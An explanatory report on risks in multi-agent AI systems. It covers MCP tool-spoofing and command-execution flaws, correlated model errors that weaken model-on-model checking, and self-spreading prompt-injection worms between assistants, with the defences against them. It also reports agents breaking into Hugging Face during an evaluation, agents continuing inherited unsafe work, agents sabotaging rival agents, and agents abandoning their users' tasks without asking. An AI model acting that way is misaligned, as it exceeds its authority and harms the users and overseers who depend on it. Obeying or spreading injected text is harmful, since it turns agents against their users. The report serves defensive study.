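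No protocol in the comparison was low-risk throughout, and MCP and Agora did worst overall. MCP was marked down for accepting new tools without verifying who supplies them and for not requiring signed updates. Agora's agents can agree to use an outdated protocol document, whose identifier doesn't show whether the text is still safe. A2A ranked in the middle, mainly because OAuth limits what an attacker can do with a stolen token. ANP did best at setup because it ties each agent's identifier to a cryptographic key, although an agent with a verified identity can still run compromised software.

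These ratings come from the researchers' reading of the protocols' designs, not from counts of real attacks. Some are debatable. The comparison treats Agent Cards as unsigned, but A2A 1.0 supports signatures. It also assumes that MCP agents share their whole context with tools, although the host is supposed to prevent this.

Anbiaee and colleagues tested one of the MCP weaknesses in an experiment. A payment assistant connected to two servers, one legitimate and one malicious, and both offered a tool with the same name for authorising payments. The researchers counted how often the assistant called the wrong one in 100 attempts:

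| How the assistant chose | Condition | Wrong server called |
|---|---|---|
| First tool in the list | Legitimate server listed first | 0 |
| First tool in the list | Malicious server listed first | 100 |
| Best match with the request | Legitimate tool had the more convincing description | 0 |
| Best match with the request | Malicious tool had the more convincing description | 100 |
| Best match, ties broken at random | Identical descriptions | 52 |

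The numbers mostly follow from the selection rules. A program that always takes the first tool will always take the malicious one if it comes first, and 52 out of 100 is about what a coin toss would give. The experiment used fixed rules instead of a language model, so it can't show how often a real assistant would make this mistake. It does show that nothing in MCP stopped the wrong call, which the malicious server received without breaking into anything.

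The researchers suggest using cryptographic signatures to tie each tool to its provider. Without changing the protocol, a host could also treat tools with the same name on different servers as separate tools, and let the user or developer specify which provider to use for payments.

### Should the protocol or the developer provide the protection?

Many of A2A's defenders would say that the people who build and run agents are responsible for these problems. Fu, Chen and colleagues attribute the risks to "implementation and usage practices" in *Safeguarding AI Agents*, a blog post on the site of the security company Palo Alto Networks. The post credits a coordination team at Google, where A2A began.

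There are good reasons for this view. A hospital and a pizza shop need different access rules, and a protocol that imposed one policy on both would probably suit neither. Two people planning a holiday together may want to share a context, so a strict rule of one owner per context would get in their way. To stop attackers from reaching private systems, another part of amit-raut's change would have blocked Agent Cards that point to internal network addresses. The Python library's maintainers objected because companies legitimately run agents at such addresses.

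The disagreement affects the count of A2A's weaknesses. Lotfi and colleagues did not count vaguely leaving a matter to developers as a deliberate design choice, but the maintainers who answered amit-raut considered the lack of context ownership to be a deliberate choice. Using the maintainers' standard would shorten the list of eleven weaknesses without making Nora's conversation any safer.

Developers don't always add what the protocol leaves out. In a reply to amit-raut, one maintainer reported fixing "a few bad patterns" in the project's own sample code. If the people closest to the protocol can make these mistakes, a small company that copies their example probably will too.

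*Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols* (Louck, Stulman and Dvir, 2025) provides evidence for both sides from tests of two other protocols. The Agent Communication Protocol made message signatures optional, and configurations that didn't enforce them were open to tampering and data theft, so mandatory rules would have helped. CORAL had a sound design for checking messages and separating sessions, but its official software failed to authenticate users properly at a gateway, so it needed better code.

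It helps to ask whether one party can solve the problem alone. The travel company can protect Nora's context by checking who created it, so a safe default in the software library might be enough. Libraries are already moving in this direction for tasks. WildFly's *A2A Jakarta 1.0.0.CR2 is released!* (2026) describes a new option in A2A's Java library for controlling which users can access which tasks.

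No company can solve identity loss alone. If the travel agent drops Nora's identity, the payment agent can't recover it. All the companies in the chain need to use the same kind of token and reject requests without one, which requires a common standard, either in the protocol or in an extension they all adopt. A company can only partly address the problem of skill claims alone. Its client can refuse to work with uncertified agents, but only if certifiers exist and issue statements in a format the client can read.

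The protocol can also require a check without specifying its outcome. A2A already requires every agent to check whether the caller has access to a task, but lets each developer decide who gets it. The same rule for contexts would let two people share a holiday plan while keeping strangers out by default.

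## Why do agents on the same infrastructure fail together?

Agents can fail together because they depend on the same thing, such as a mobile network, a control centre, a software library or a language model. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. It doesn't require a sender to lie or, unlike a cascade, an error to pass from one agent to the next. For example, a power cut can stop every lift in a building without any lift affecting another.

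### The beta-factor model

The usual protection against failure is a spare. Suppose a junction has three roadside units, any of which can broadcast the signal timings. If each fails on 1% of days and the failures are independent, the probability that all three fail on a given day is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million.

The beta-factor model, which reliability engineers developed in the 1970s for nuclear power stations, drops the assumption of independence. It supposes that a fraction β of each unit's failures has a shared cause that disables every unit, and that the rest are independent. If each of *n* units fails with probability *p*, the probability that all of them fail is about:

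βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ

If a tenth of failures have a shared cause (β = 0.1), the probability that all three roadside units fail is 0.001 + 0.009³, where the first term is the probability of a shared failure and the second is the probability that three separate failures coincide. The total is about one in 1,000, a thousand times what it would be if all failures were independent.

| Number of units | All fail, if failures are independent | All fail, if β = 0.1 |
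|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 925 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000,000 | About 1 in 1,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000,000 | About 1 in 1,000 |

The second unit helps a lot, the third only slightly, and the fourth hardly at all. Reducing β to 0.01 would cut the risk for three units to about one in 10,000. The city would therefore do better to put one unit on a separate power supply than to buy a fourth.

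Average failure rates don't reveal a shared cause. In a fleet of 1,000 cars, each with a 1% chance of stopping on any given day, an average of ten cars stop per day whatever β is. If β is 0.1, about nine stop on a typical day, and all 1,000 stop on one day in a thousand, or roughly once every three years. An operator with enough tow trucks for ten cars could run for years before discovering the problem.

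β is difficult to estimate for a new system because shared failures are rare and there may be no record of any. Also, in the model a shared cause disables either all the units or none, whereas a real one often disables only some.

### A blackout in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco. Waymo's driverless taxis began stopping at dark traffic lights.

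Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. According to Waymo's own account, *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a car may also ask human staff to confirm its choice. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the blackout caused a spike in requests. Staff fell behind, and some cars waited in the road for an answer. Waymo had introduced the checks out of caution in its early days and hadn't yet adapted them to a larger fleet.

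*San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Frances Wang, 2026) reports that city officials cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, describes more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. The whole fleet had 800 to 1,000 cars, according to *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch* (Gioino, 2026). If so, SFCTA's figure can't be a count of separate cars, and some cars must have stopped more than once.

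People had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases. SFCTA also reports that at least three cars obstructed emergency services. They delayed one ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters at two fires, including the one at the substation.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Smith points out in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some robotaxis were blocking others. If car A is stuck behind car B, answering A's request first achieves nothing. Software that treats each car as independent would have no basis for helping B first.

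The blackout also knocked out mobile networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Remote staff are the backup when a car can't handle a situation alone, so the power cut may have weakened that backup just as the cars needed it. It's unclear how much this contributed, because Waymo mentioned only the backlog in its account.

### How a queue gets out of hand

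Suppose 500 cars each ask for help once within ten minutes, and staff can answer ten requests a minute. These figures are hypothetical, because Waymo declined to tell the city how many remote staff it has relative to its fleet. After ten minutes, staff have answered 100 requests and 400 cars are still waiting, so the last car waits another 40 minutes.

The same staff could keep up on a normal day. If each car sent one request an hour, about eight would arrive each minute. The blackout raises this to 50 because it gives every car the same reason to send a request at the same time.

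In general, if *N* cars each send a request within *t* minutes and staff answer *c* requests a minute, the last car waits about *N*/*c* − *t* minutes. Doubling the staff would cut the last car's wait from 40 minutes to 15. Halving the number of requests would have the same effect and would probably be cheaper. Waiting cars can also trap other cars, which then send requests of their own. If those cars send 100 more requests, the last car waits ten minutes longer.

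Waymo has tried to reduce the requests. Chinmay Jain, a product director at the company, told a city hearing in March 2026 that Waymo can now notify its whole fleet of a regional outage, so that cars at dark traffic lights don't need to contact staff. These notices might not help in other emergencies. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) reports that Waymo cars were involved in gridlock again during the Fourth of July celebrations, and that the mayor then asked for statewide standards for major events and emergencies.

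Shanghai regulates the number of staff instead. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an unofficial guide compiled with the help of language models, summarises the city's rules for test and demonstration vehicles. A company must have one remote safety officer per car unless it gets approval for fewer, and the minimum is one for every three cars. At that minimum, the 500 cars in the example would have 167 officers, who could keep up with the blackout even if each request took three minutes. The company must also send someone to a stranded driverless car within 15 minutes.

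Such ratios are expensive and reduce the labour savings that driverless taxis are supposed to bring. Even 500 officers can't respond to a car that has lost its connection.

### A hundred cars stop in Wuhan

On the evening of 31 March 2026, driverless taxis stopped in the middle of roads across Wuhan, most likely because of a lost connection. The taxis were from Apollo Go, a service of the Chinese technology company Baidu. In Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026), a traffic police officer puts the number of stopped taxis at 100 or more.

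Some passengers were stuck for nearly two hours. The doors opened, but getting out could mean stepping into heavy traffic. Police reported no injuries, although videos showed that other vehicles had rear-ended some of the cars.

The police blamed a "system failure", and an automated message in one car mentioned a "network issue". Wang Zhen reports in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* that Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, thought it more likely that the cars had lost contact with Baidu's backend system than that their driving software had failed. A Chinese commentary, 数智研究社's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), states as fact, without giving a source, that the cars lost their link to the cloud and then followed a rule to stop where they were.

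Neither Baidu nor the government had published the cause by late July, according to The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026). In September, FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reported that Baidu still hadn't disclosed the cause or what it had changed. Even if the lost link is the right explanation, nobody outside the investigation knows why the link failed.

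If the cars did stop because of a lost link, each one may have worked as its designers intended. Under what the industry calls a minimal-risk strategy, a car that can't safely continue brings itself to a stop. For one car on a quiet street, stopping in the lane may be tolerable. But when a single fault cuts the link to a hundred cars, the same rule makes all of them stop and block traffic, some of them on elevated roads.

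In April, Chinese regulators responded by suspending new robotaxi licences nationwide, which also stopped Baidu's competitors from adding cars or expanding to new cities. They ordered a safety review, and after it ended in late June, some cities gradually began issuing permits again. By early August, people could book Apollo Go cars in three outlying districts of Wuhan, but not in the busy centre.

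On 30 July, China also issued GB 44721-2026, its first mandatory safety standard for cars that drive themselves, which takes effect in July 2027. 华龙网's *自动驾驶有了安全准入基线 从这些方面读懂新国标* (2026) quotes one of the drafters, Sun Hang, as saying that if no driver is there to take over, the car must aim to stop in a safe area where it won't obstruct traffic. According to 数智研究社, the June draft also required the car to manage with its onboard systems if its connection became unstable or remote help failed. TechNode reports that the final text covers remote assistance. The ministry had published a draft in February, so the standard isn't simply a reaction to Wuhan.

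In November 2026, California ordered Waymo to stop driving on the state's freeways because of an "imminent hazard", according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026). Waymo linked the order to encounters with construction zones on a single road, Highway 101. It makes sense for the order to cover every car, because cars with the same driving software are likely to make the same mistake at the next construction zone.

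### Why these failures matter for V2X

V2X radio was not involved in the San Francisco failure, where the cars were waiting for human staff, and there is no sign that it played any part in Wuhan. But cars that use V2X also share dependencies. A fault in satellite positioning could put a false position in every car's safety messages at once, and comparing the messages with each other might not reveal the error.

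Certificates are a shared dependency too, but a fault in issuing them would disrupt warnings more slowly. If the authorities stopped issuing them, cars could keep sending trusted warnings until their stored certificates ran out, which would leave some time to repair the fault.

Robotaxis are also an extreme case. One company designs, updates and supervises the entire fleet, whereas V2X will connect cars from many manufacturers, so the other cars would keep working if one manufacturer's software had a bug. As long as V2X only warns drivers, they can keep driving if it fails, instead of being stopped in the road. The risk will grow if cars start relying on V2X to brake or cross junctions.

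### One launch command in every official library

Products from unrelated companies can share a weakness if they use the same software library. The dispute over the official MCP libraries, which began with OX Security's disclosure in April 2026, concerns such a weakness.

An AI application can use MCP to work with a server on the same computer. It starts the server by running a command from its settings, such as one that opens a calendar program, and then exchanges messages with it through standard input and output (STDIO). The official MCP libraries pass the command to the operating system without checking it, which is reasonable if only the computer's owner can edit the settings. But if a stranger can change them, perhaps through an unprotected web form or by tricking the AI model, the stranger can replace the command with one that copies a customer database.

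OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* reports the same behaviour in the official libraries for every supported programming language, including Python, TypeScript, Java and Rust. Rewriting a program in another language often removes some bugs, because the second team makes different mistakes. It didn't help here because the behaviour was a design decision that every version followed.

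OX ran commands on six live platforms, and nine of 11 MCP registries accepted its malicious test entry. These tests are better evidence than its estimates of how many systems are exposed. OX counted over 7,000 publicly accessible servers and estimated up to 200,000 vulnerable ones, along with 150 million downloads. Patch Day Alert's *Anthropic's MCP gives every downstream app unauthenticated RCE* warns that automated systems inflate download counts. OX also has a reason to choose large numbers because it sells software that detects this problem.

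Anthropic declined to change the design. OX says the company considers it a secure default and expects developers to check the input. VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw* reports that Anthropic's only word on the record was "expected".

There is a reasonable case for Anthropic's position, because the feature exists to start programs and a library that could not run commands would be useless. According to Patch Day Alert, the security company ARMO argued that the feature is no more dangerous than installing an ordinary software package, which can also run code on the developer's machine. But developers usually know that installing a package means running someone else's code, and they may not realise that a field on a settings page they build can launch any program on the server.

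OX wanted the libraries to accept only approved commands and said this would protect every product built on them. Without that change, each product needs its own repair. OX's table of serious flaws covers ten products and marks only three as patched.

A list of approved commands isn't a complete solution either. Upsonic, one of the ten products, had such a list, but OX got around it through the options passed to `npx`, a tool that downloads and runs other code. Checking only the program's name would miss this.

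The beta-factor model understates the danger from an attacker because it treats failures as random events with a fixed probability. An attacker who finds a shared weakness can choose when to use it, so the weakness might cause no trouble for two years and then affect thousands of servers in one night.

### Different models that make the same mistakes

Agents can also fail together without sharing any code, if their language models tend to make the same errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured this across more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one leaderboard's questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models choosing at random among the three wrong ones would agree only a third of the time.

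Models from the same company made more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their companies and architectures differed. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that errors became more similar as models improved, and that a model judging other models' answers tended to favour models similar to itself.

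This matters when a company uses one model to check another. Suppose two models each misread 5% of invoices, and the company investigates any disagreement. If their errors were independent, both would misread the same invoice 0.25% of the time. If each error were also a random choice among three wrong readings, the models would agree on a wrong reading for fewer than one invoice in 1,000.

Suppose instead that the second model also misreads 40% of the invoices that the first misreads, and that the two give the same wrong reading in 60% of those cases. The check then misses errors on 5% × 40% × 60% = 1.2% of invoices, or 12 in 1,000. The second model still catches most of the first one's errors, but it is much less useful than the independent calculation suggests.

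Both studies predate the models that companies use now, and they mostly rely on benchmark questions rather than tasks done by agents. The 60% figure is therefore a poor guide to how often two current travel agents would make the same bad booking, but it's still good evidence against assuming that models from different companies make independent errors.

### One fix for everyone

The best argument for sharing infrastructure despite these risks is that one repair can reach everyone. After the San Francisco blackout, Waymo sent its whole fleet an update about power cuts. If a company has 10,000 separate connectors, as in the earlier example of agents and tools, someone has to find and repair each faulty one. OX wanted Anthropic to change the MCP libraries because a repair there would reach the many products that use them.

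How quickly a fix arrives depends on who controls the updates. Waymo can update its own cars, but the developers of an MCP library can only publish a new version and hope that others install it. Eon, for example, was still running version 0.3 of A2A five months after version 1.0 came out. OX's claim that a change to the libraries would protect everyone "instantly" is therefore too optimistic, although making one change would still be far easier than making hundreds.

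Fast updates can also spread a new mistake. An operator can limit this by updating ten cars out of 1,000 first and watching them for a few days. The other 990 keep the old fault during that time, so the delay makes sense for a routine improvement but less so when attackers are already using the flaw.

Keeping some diversity in the infrastructure reduces the size of the worst failure but may make failures more frequent. Take a hypothetical city with 1,000 robotaxis on one shared system and tow crews that can clear 100 cars an hour. If the system fails and all the cars stop, the last one waits ten hours and the average car blocks the road for five, for a total of 5,000 car-hours of blockage. If two independent systems each control 500 cars, one failure causes 1,250 car-hours, because half as many cars stop and each waits half as long on average.

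With two systems, there are about twice as many failures, but each failure does a quarter of the damage, so the expected damage halves. The benefit disappears if each system fails twice as often as the single one, which could happen if two smaller teams test their software less thoroughly than one large team. Diversity is therefore most valuable where harm grows faster than the number of failed agents, as it does when the failed agents compete for the same tow trucks or emergency staff.

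Diversity in one layer doesn't protect agents from failures in another. Two independently written libraries can implement the same protocol, so agents can still communicate, and a coding error in one library doesn't harm users of the other. But both libraries would inherit any gap in the protocol's specification, such as A2A's lack of an owner for each conversation. Both could also run on the same cloud service and stop when it does.

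An agent may not need a backup of everything if its fallback can work without the dependency that failed. During a network outage, a robotaxi that can pull over to the kerb using only its own sensors and onboard computer would still delay its passengers, but it wouldn't block an ambulance.

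## How does one agent's error spread to others?

An error cascades when one agent's output makes a second agent fail, and the second agent's output then makes a third one fail. In a common-cause failure, such as the one that stopped the taxis in Wuhan, several agents fail because of the same underlying fault. The two need different remedies. Cutting a connection protects every agent beyond it from a cascade, but it would not have kept the taxis running.

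A small error grows into a large one as it spreads if each agent passes on more error than it received, and it fades if each passes on less.

### Braking along a line of cars

Suppose 20 cars follow a leader under automatic control, and the leader briefly slows by 5 km/h. If each car slows by 5% more than the one ahead, the last car slows by 1.05²⁰ ≈ 2.7 times as much as the leader, or 13 km/h. If each slows by 5% less than the one ahead, the last car slows by 0.95²⁰ ≈ 36% as much as the leader, or 1.8 km/h. Engineers call a line of cars "string stable" when the slowdown shrinks from car to car, as in the second case.

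A test with two cars could easily miss a 5% difference, but the difference compounds from car to car. In a line of 60 amplifying cars, the last would have to slow by 93 km/h, which at motorway speed means almost stopping.

Adaptive cruise control, which uses radar to follow the car ahead, can amplify braking because it reacts late. By the time the car responds, the gap has already begun to shrink, so the car has to brake harder than the one ahead to recover the lost distance. A longer gap allows a gentler response but reduces the number of cars a lane can carry. At 108 km/h, a lane of five-metre cars could in theory carry about 2,200 cars an hour with a gap of 1.5 seconds (45 metres) and 4,700 with a gap of 0.6 seconds (18 metres).

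Radio removes much of the delay. In cooperative adaptive cruise control, the car ahead broadcasts that it is braking, and the car behind can start to brake before the gap changes. The car behind has no lost distance to recover, so it can drive closer without amplifying the disturbance.

If the link drops, the car must rely on radar again, which requires the longer gap. To fall back from 18 metres to 45, it might drive 2 metres per second slower than the car ahead for 13.5 seconds, which disturbs the cars behind it. A few such cars do limited harm. If five of the 20 cars lose their links and each amplify a disturbance by 5%, while the other 15 each damp it by 5%, it still shrinks to 59% of its original size. It grows only if at least 11 of the 20 cars amplify it.

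*Impact of Communication Loss on MPC based Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control* (2021) simulated lines of 5 to 25 vehicles whose radios lost up to 60% of messages. Cars with radio responded faster and damped disturbances better than cars with ordinary adaptive cruise control. Keeping a constant time gap, so that the distance between cars grows with speed, worked better than keeping a constant distance. A longer time gap also helped when messages went missing, but it reduced the number of cars the road could carry. The simulation dropped messages at random, but a tunnel or a jammer could block every message for several seconds, which would probably be harder to handle.

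### Text that spreads between AI agents

A hidden instruction that redirects an AI agent can also tell the agent to pass the text on, which lets it spread like an infection. The number of further agents that each infected agent infects, on average, is the reproduction number:

R = contacts per infected agent × chance that a contact takes up the text

If an infected agent contacts 20 others and has a 10% chance of passing the error to each, it infects two on average, so R is 2. One infected agent leads to two new ones, then four, and about 1,000 in the tenth round. If the chance is 4%, R is 0.8, so 100 infected agents lead to 80 new ones, then 64, and about 11 in the tenth round.

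Researchers first demonstrated such spread in laboratories in 2024. Morris II, named after Robert Morris's 1988 program, spread between email assistants that stored incoming messages and reused them when writing new ones. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) calls it a "zero-click" worm, meaning that no user had to open anything. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes two other demonstrations. Agent Smith spread an image through simulated agents that met in pairs, and Prompt Infection spread text between agents that exchanged messages.

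An error can spread even between agents that have no direct connection. In *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), each AI assistant had its own user and a private memory, and the only link between assistants was the documents their users shared. The researchers planted one poisoned document in each of 36 simulated workplaces and social settings with 3 to 12 assistants. The share of assistants that adopted the planted goal ranged from 38% with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna to 98% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

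Low exposure limited the spread more than resistance did. An uninfected assistant that read an infected document adopted the goal 69–100% of the time, depending on the model. But only 18–55% of the documents that uninfected assistants read were infected, partly because infected assistants often didn't copy the infectious text into what they wrote.

In larger simulations with 30 assistants and three poisoned documents, assistants infected early passed the attack to an average of 1.3 to 2.1 others. That average fell below 1 only as uninfected assistants ran out, by which time the attack had reached 60–100% of all assistants. More than half of the infected assistants infected nobody, while the most prolific fifth caused 69% of the transmissions. One document led to 22 of the 30 infections in its run and was still infecting new readers 41 time steps after an assistant wrote it. Clearing an assistant's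 memory doesn't end an outbreak, because a document still in circulation can reinfect the assistant.

The attack was expensive to develop against the stronger models. It took 4,002 trial runs for GPT-5.6 Luna, and the researchers gave up on Grok 4.6 after 571 because of the cost. They warn that this doesn't show Grok is immune, since Luna had looked similarly resistant at a comparable stage.

*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studied how a text spread between agents that met in pairs, exchanged messages and then forgot everything about the conversation except what they had saved in files. Agents that had saved the text in a file that their software loads at every start passed it on in 55% of meetings, compared with 17% for agents that had saved it elsewhere, mostly because the latter overlooked it. At those rates, an agent with the text has to meet at least two others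 in the first case and at least six in the second for the text to keep spreading.

Harmful texts generally spread less well than harmless ones, and many texts changed as they spread. Several meetings later, one that promoted American dominance had become a message about the operating system the agents ran on. More capable models weren't always less susceptible. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to spread the text, while GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

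*AgentWorm* (2026) projects a much higher R, of 21 to 32, for agents with five contacts per cycle of interaction. The projection assumes that operators clean up only 5% of infected agents in each cycle, so a typical infected agent goes on infecting others for about 20 cycles. If operators cleaned up half, the same formula would give an R of about 1.6 to 2.4, which is still above 1. The speed of the clean-up therefore matters as much as the number of contacts.

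### Has it happened outside the laboratory?

There is evidence of attempts to spread instructions among agents, but not of a large outbreak. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had tens of thousands of agents at its peak. *Share-Borne AI Virus* cites a count of 506 posts there with hidden instructions for AI readers within 72 hours. Papadopoulos and colleagues found several attempts at self-spreading text on Moltbook but no evidence that any had been very successful. Their usual methods for spreading such text also failed in a simulated version of the network they built. Agents were more suspicious of posts than of direct messages, and unrelated posts diluted the text.

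OpenAI disclosed in September 2026 that GPT-Red, its internal system for testing attacks, had found self-copying instructions in simulated environments. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports that agents copied the instructions into their own emails and files, but that OpenAI saw no effect outside the simulated tools.

A real incident in July 2026 may have involved another kind of cascade, in which agents recruited each other. During a security evaluation, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board, and about 700 took part in the attack. Wu and colleagues point out that the agents could also have found the board independently or through information in their shared tasks.

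Wu and colleagues tested whether agents continue unsafe work that they inherit. Across 20 scenarios, agents took a prohibited action in 0–5% of normal tasks. The rate was 40–95% when they received a record of unsafe work already in progress, which was 5 to 45 percentage points higher than when someone directly requested the same harmful result. An agent that almost never starts unsafe work may therefore still continue it. The researchers used a modified model to write the unsafe records and didn't test whether the behaviour passed to a third agent, so the experiment measured whether agents would continue unsafe work, but not whether that behaviour would spread further.

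### Wrong results that later agents treat as fact

Ordinary mistakes can spread without any attacker. *The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026) gives the example of an agent that records a company's costs as $71.2 billion instead of $63.1 billion. A second agent uses the false figure to calculate a rise of 8.3%, and a third writes that supply problems have driven up costs. A fourth, which has no access to the company's accounts, finds the report consistent and approves it.

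The researchers planted 346 such errors in a chain of four agents that analysed company filings. The errors became harder to detect as they moved along. GPT-4o, acting as an auditor without the source documents, flagged 72% of them after the first agent but only 51% after the last. A separate experiment compared where to put the checks:

| Where the check took place | Errors that survived | Quality score (1–5) |
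|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 60.7% | 4.16 |
| After the last agent | 58.4% | 4.44 |
| At every handoff | 16.2% | 3.93 |

The comparison is a little unfair to the final check, which could flag an error but not send it back for correction. For the same reason, the first two rows describe essentially the same reports, so the difference in their quality scores is presumably chance. Some of the drop to 3.93 could also be chance, but part of it occurred because the next agent left out the false number without putting in the right one in about a third of the cases where a check caught an error.

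The check after the first agent caught 75% of errors and the one after the third caught 11%, so a company that can run only one check should put it at the first handoff. However, the checks worked by matching numbers against reference data, which many tasks don't have.

Long chains of agents lose information even when no agent introduces a new mistake. If each handoff preserves a fact 95% of the time, the fact survives five handoffs 77% of the time and ten handoffs 60% of the time. *Faithful, Not Corrective* (2026) found that how faithfully each agent in a chain copies what it receives matters more than how well it writes. The paper also cites earlier work in which accuracy collapsed within five stages.

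An error also tends to become visible only several steps after it occurs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traced 95 failed runs and found a median of five steps between the original error and the first visible symptom. In one of the systems studied, 90% of the failed runs contained evidence contradicting the error, but the agents never used it.

Sometimes the records don't show the influence. In *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains* (2026), one agent read a slanted selection of genuine social media comments before giving its opinion to the next. The opinions of later agents shifted too, although the agents almost never repeated what the comments claimed. Hiding the comments from the later agents cut the shift by 54% over two handoffs, so a good part of it still came through the first agent's opinion.

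### How connections affect the growth of an error

How far an error spreads depends on how the agents are arranged as well as on the length of the chain. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, planted one outdated statement in teams built with six popular software frameworks. The statement reached every agent in five of the six frameworks, including in teams with a reviewer. In two frameworks where a coordinator directs the workers, an error from the coordinator reached every agent, while one from a worker reached only 10–16% of them.

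Their model adds correction to the reproduction number. Suppose each agent reads messages from *k* others, adopts an error from any one of them with probability β per round, and drops an error it already holds with probability δ. The error grows at first if:

*k*β > δ

With five contacts and a 10% chance of adoption, agents would have to drop the error in more than half of all rounds to stop it from growing. In the experiments, agents rarely corrected themselves, and their fitted chance of dropping the error in a round (δ) was at most 2.5%. However, the statement was planted in an agent's instructions, which agents have good reason to trust. A bare false claim inserted as an ordinary message usually didn't reach the final result.

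Measurements of error growth can misrepresent how far errors spread between agents. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes an automated judge that counted an agent as wrong when the agent was only reporting a teammate's mistake, which would make errors seem to spread further than they did. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports that independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times under a central coordinator. The independent agents exchanged no messages, so the 17.2 figure can't measure spread between them. Error amplification also had no statistically significant effect on performance after controlling for other factors, and the coordinator added 285% overhead.

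### What stops a cascade, and what does it cost?

Safeguards don't have to be perfect to stop an error from spreading. The average number of agents that each infected agent infects, R, is its number of contacts multiplied by the chance of infecting each one, and an outbreak tends to die out when R is below 1. If an infected agent has 20 contacts and a 10% chance of infecting each, halving both numbers cuts R from 2 to 0.5.

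The easiest measure against self-spreading text is to warn agents about it. Papadopoulos and colleagues added a paragraph about such text to agents' instructions, and infections almost disappeared, even when the researchers tried to develop new texts to overcome the warning. Some warned agents also persuaded infected ones to delete the text. Such a warning wouldn't help against a wrong number in a report, because it looks like any other number.

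Screening what an assistant stores in its memory also reduces uptake. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, a classifier flagged every infected memory but also 4 of 24 harmless ones that resembled instructions. Such a filter might stop an assistant from storing a user's standing request for prices in euros. Screening the most widely shared documents first would take less work and could still prevent much of the spread, since a few documents caused many of the infections.

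Isolation removes all contacts, but developers may have less of it than they think. Wu and colleagues showed that two supposedly separate test environments could exchange data through a default network setting. Turning the network off blocked the exchange and still let programs run locally, but an agent without a network can't search for flights or call another company's agent. Allowing only approved outside services is a reasonable compromise, although someone has to keep the list up to date. It would have blocked the main attack in *Share-Borne AI Virus*, which relied on an external service.

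Message limits reduce contact between agents but don't eliminate it. If each contact has a 10% chance of infection, a limit of nine contacts keeps R, the average number of agents that each infected agent infects, at 0.9. The same limit also stops an agent from sending a genuine warning to a tenth agent. Limits on total spending help against loops of pointless messages between agents. Budzyn and colleagues recommend a budget for each workflow, but caution that a tight one can interrupt legitimate work.

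Checking messages between agents takes time and computing power. Xie and colleagues built a filter that splits each message into separate claims, compares them with what the agents have already confirmed, and sends contradictions back to the sender. The lightest version kept a planted error out of the final result in 89% of runs, compared with 32% when agents only reviewed their own work. The strictest version reached 94%, but it used 2.7 times as many tokens (the units of text that a model processes) as the lightest and took 218 seconds per successful task instead of 150. The extra five points may justify the added time and computing for a payment, but probably not for a restaurant recommendation.

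## Can agents coordinate in ways nobody designed?

AI agents have settled on shared words, kept prices high and divided up work without anyone telling them to, mostly in experiments. Emergent coordination is joint behaviour that no designer or user specified. It can occur even when each agent does exactly what its owner asked and, unlike self-spreading instructions, it doesn't require text to copy itself from one agent to the next.

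Shared infrastructure can make it easier for agents to coordinate in ways nobody designed. A channel lets agents exchange messages, and a shared memory, such as a forum, lets one agent use what another learned hours earlier. Stable identities let an agent recognise a partner that treated it well or badly before. If agents can quickly observe what others do, they can also respond to each other without exchanging messages.

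Developers often give agents ways to coordinate on purpose, because coordination is useful. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes 45 agents that shared a forum while they searched 15 open-source projects for security flaws. They found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, whereas agents working alone found 21 using 6.5 million. These totals overstate the group's advantage, because the lone agents had to search only the core of each project and about half of the group's finds were elsewhere. Within the core, the two methods found a similar number of flaws per token. Both searches found the same 12 flaws, and the lone agents found nine that the group had missed.

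Agents can also coordinate against a user's interests. In another of Anthropic's experiments, three agents were each told to rewrite the same program in a different programming language. The agents resorted to sabotage in many runs, but 98% of runs with the Mythos 5 model ended in a truce. In several, the agents held a contest to see which version ran best. This was better than sabotage, but the losers gave up the task their users had set without asking those users.

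### How high prices can last without an agreement

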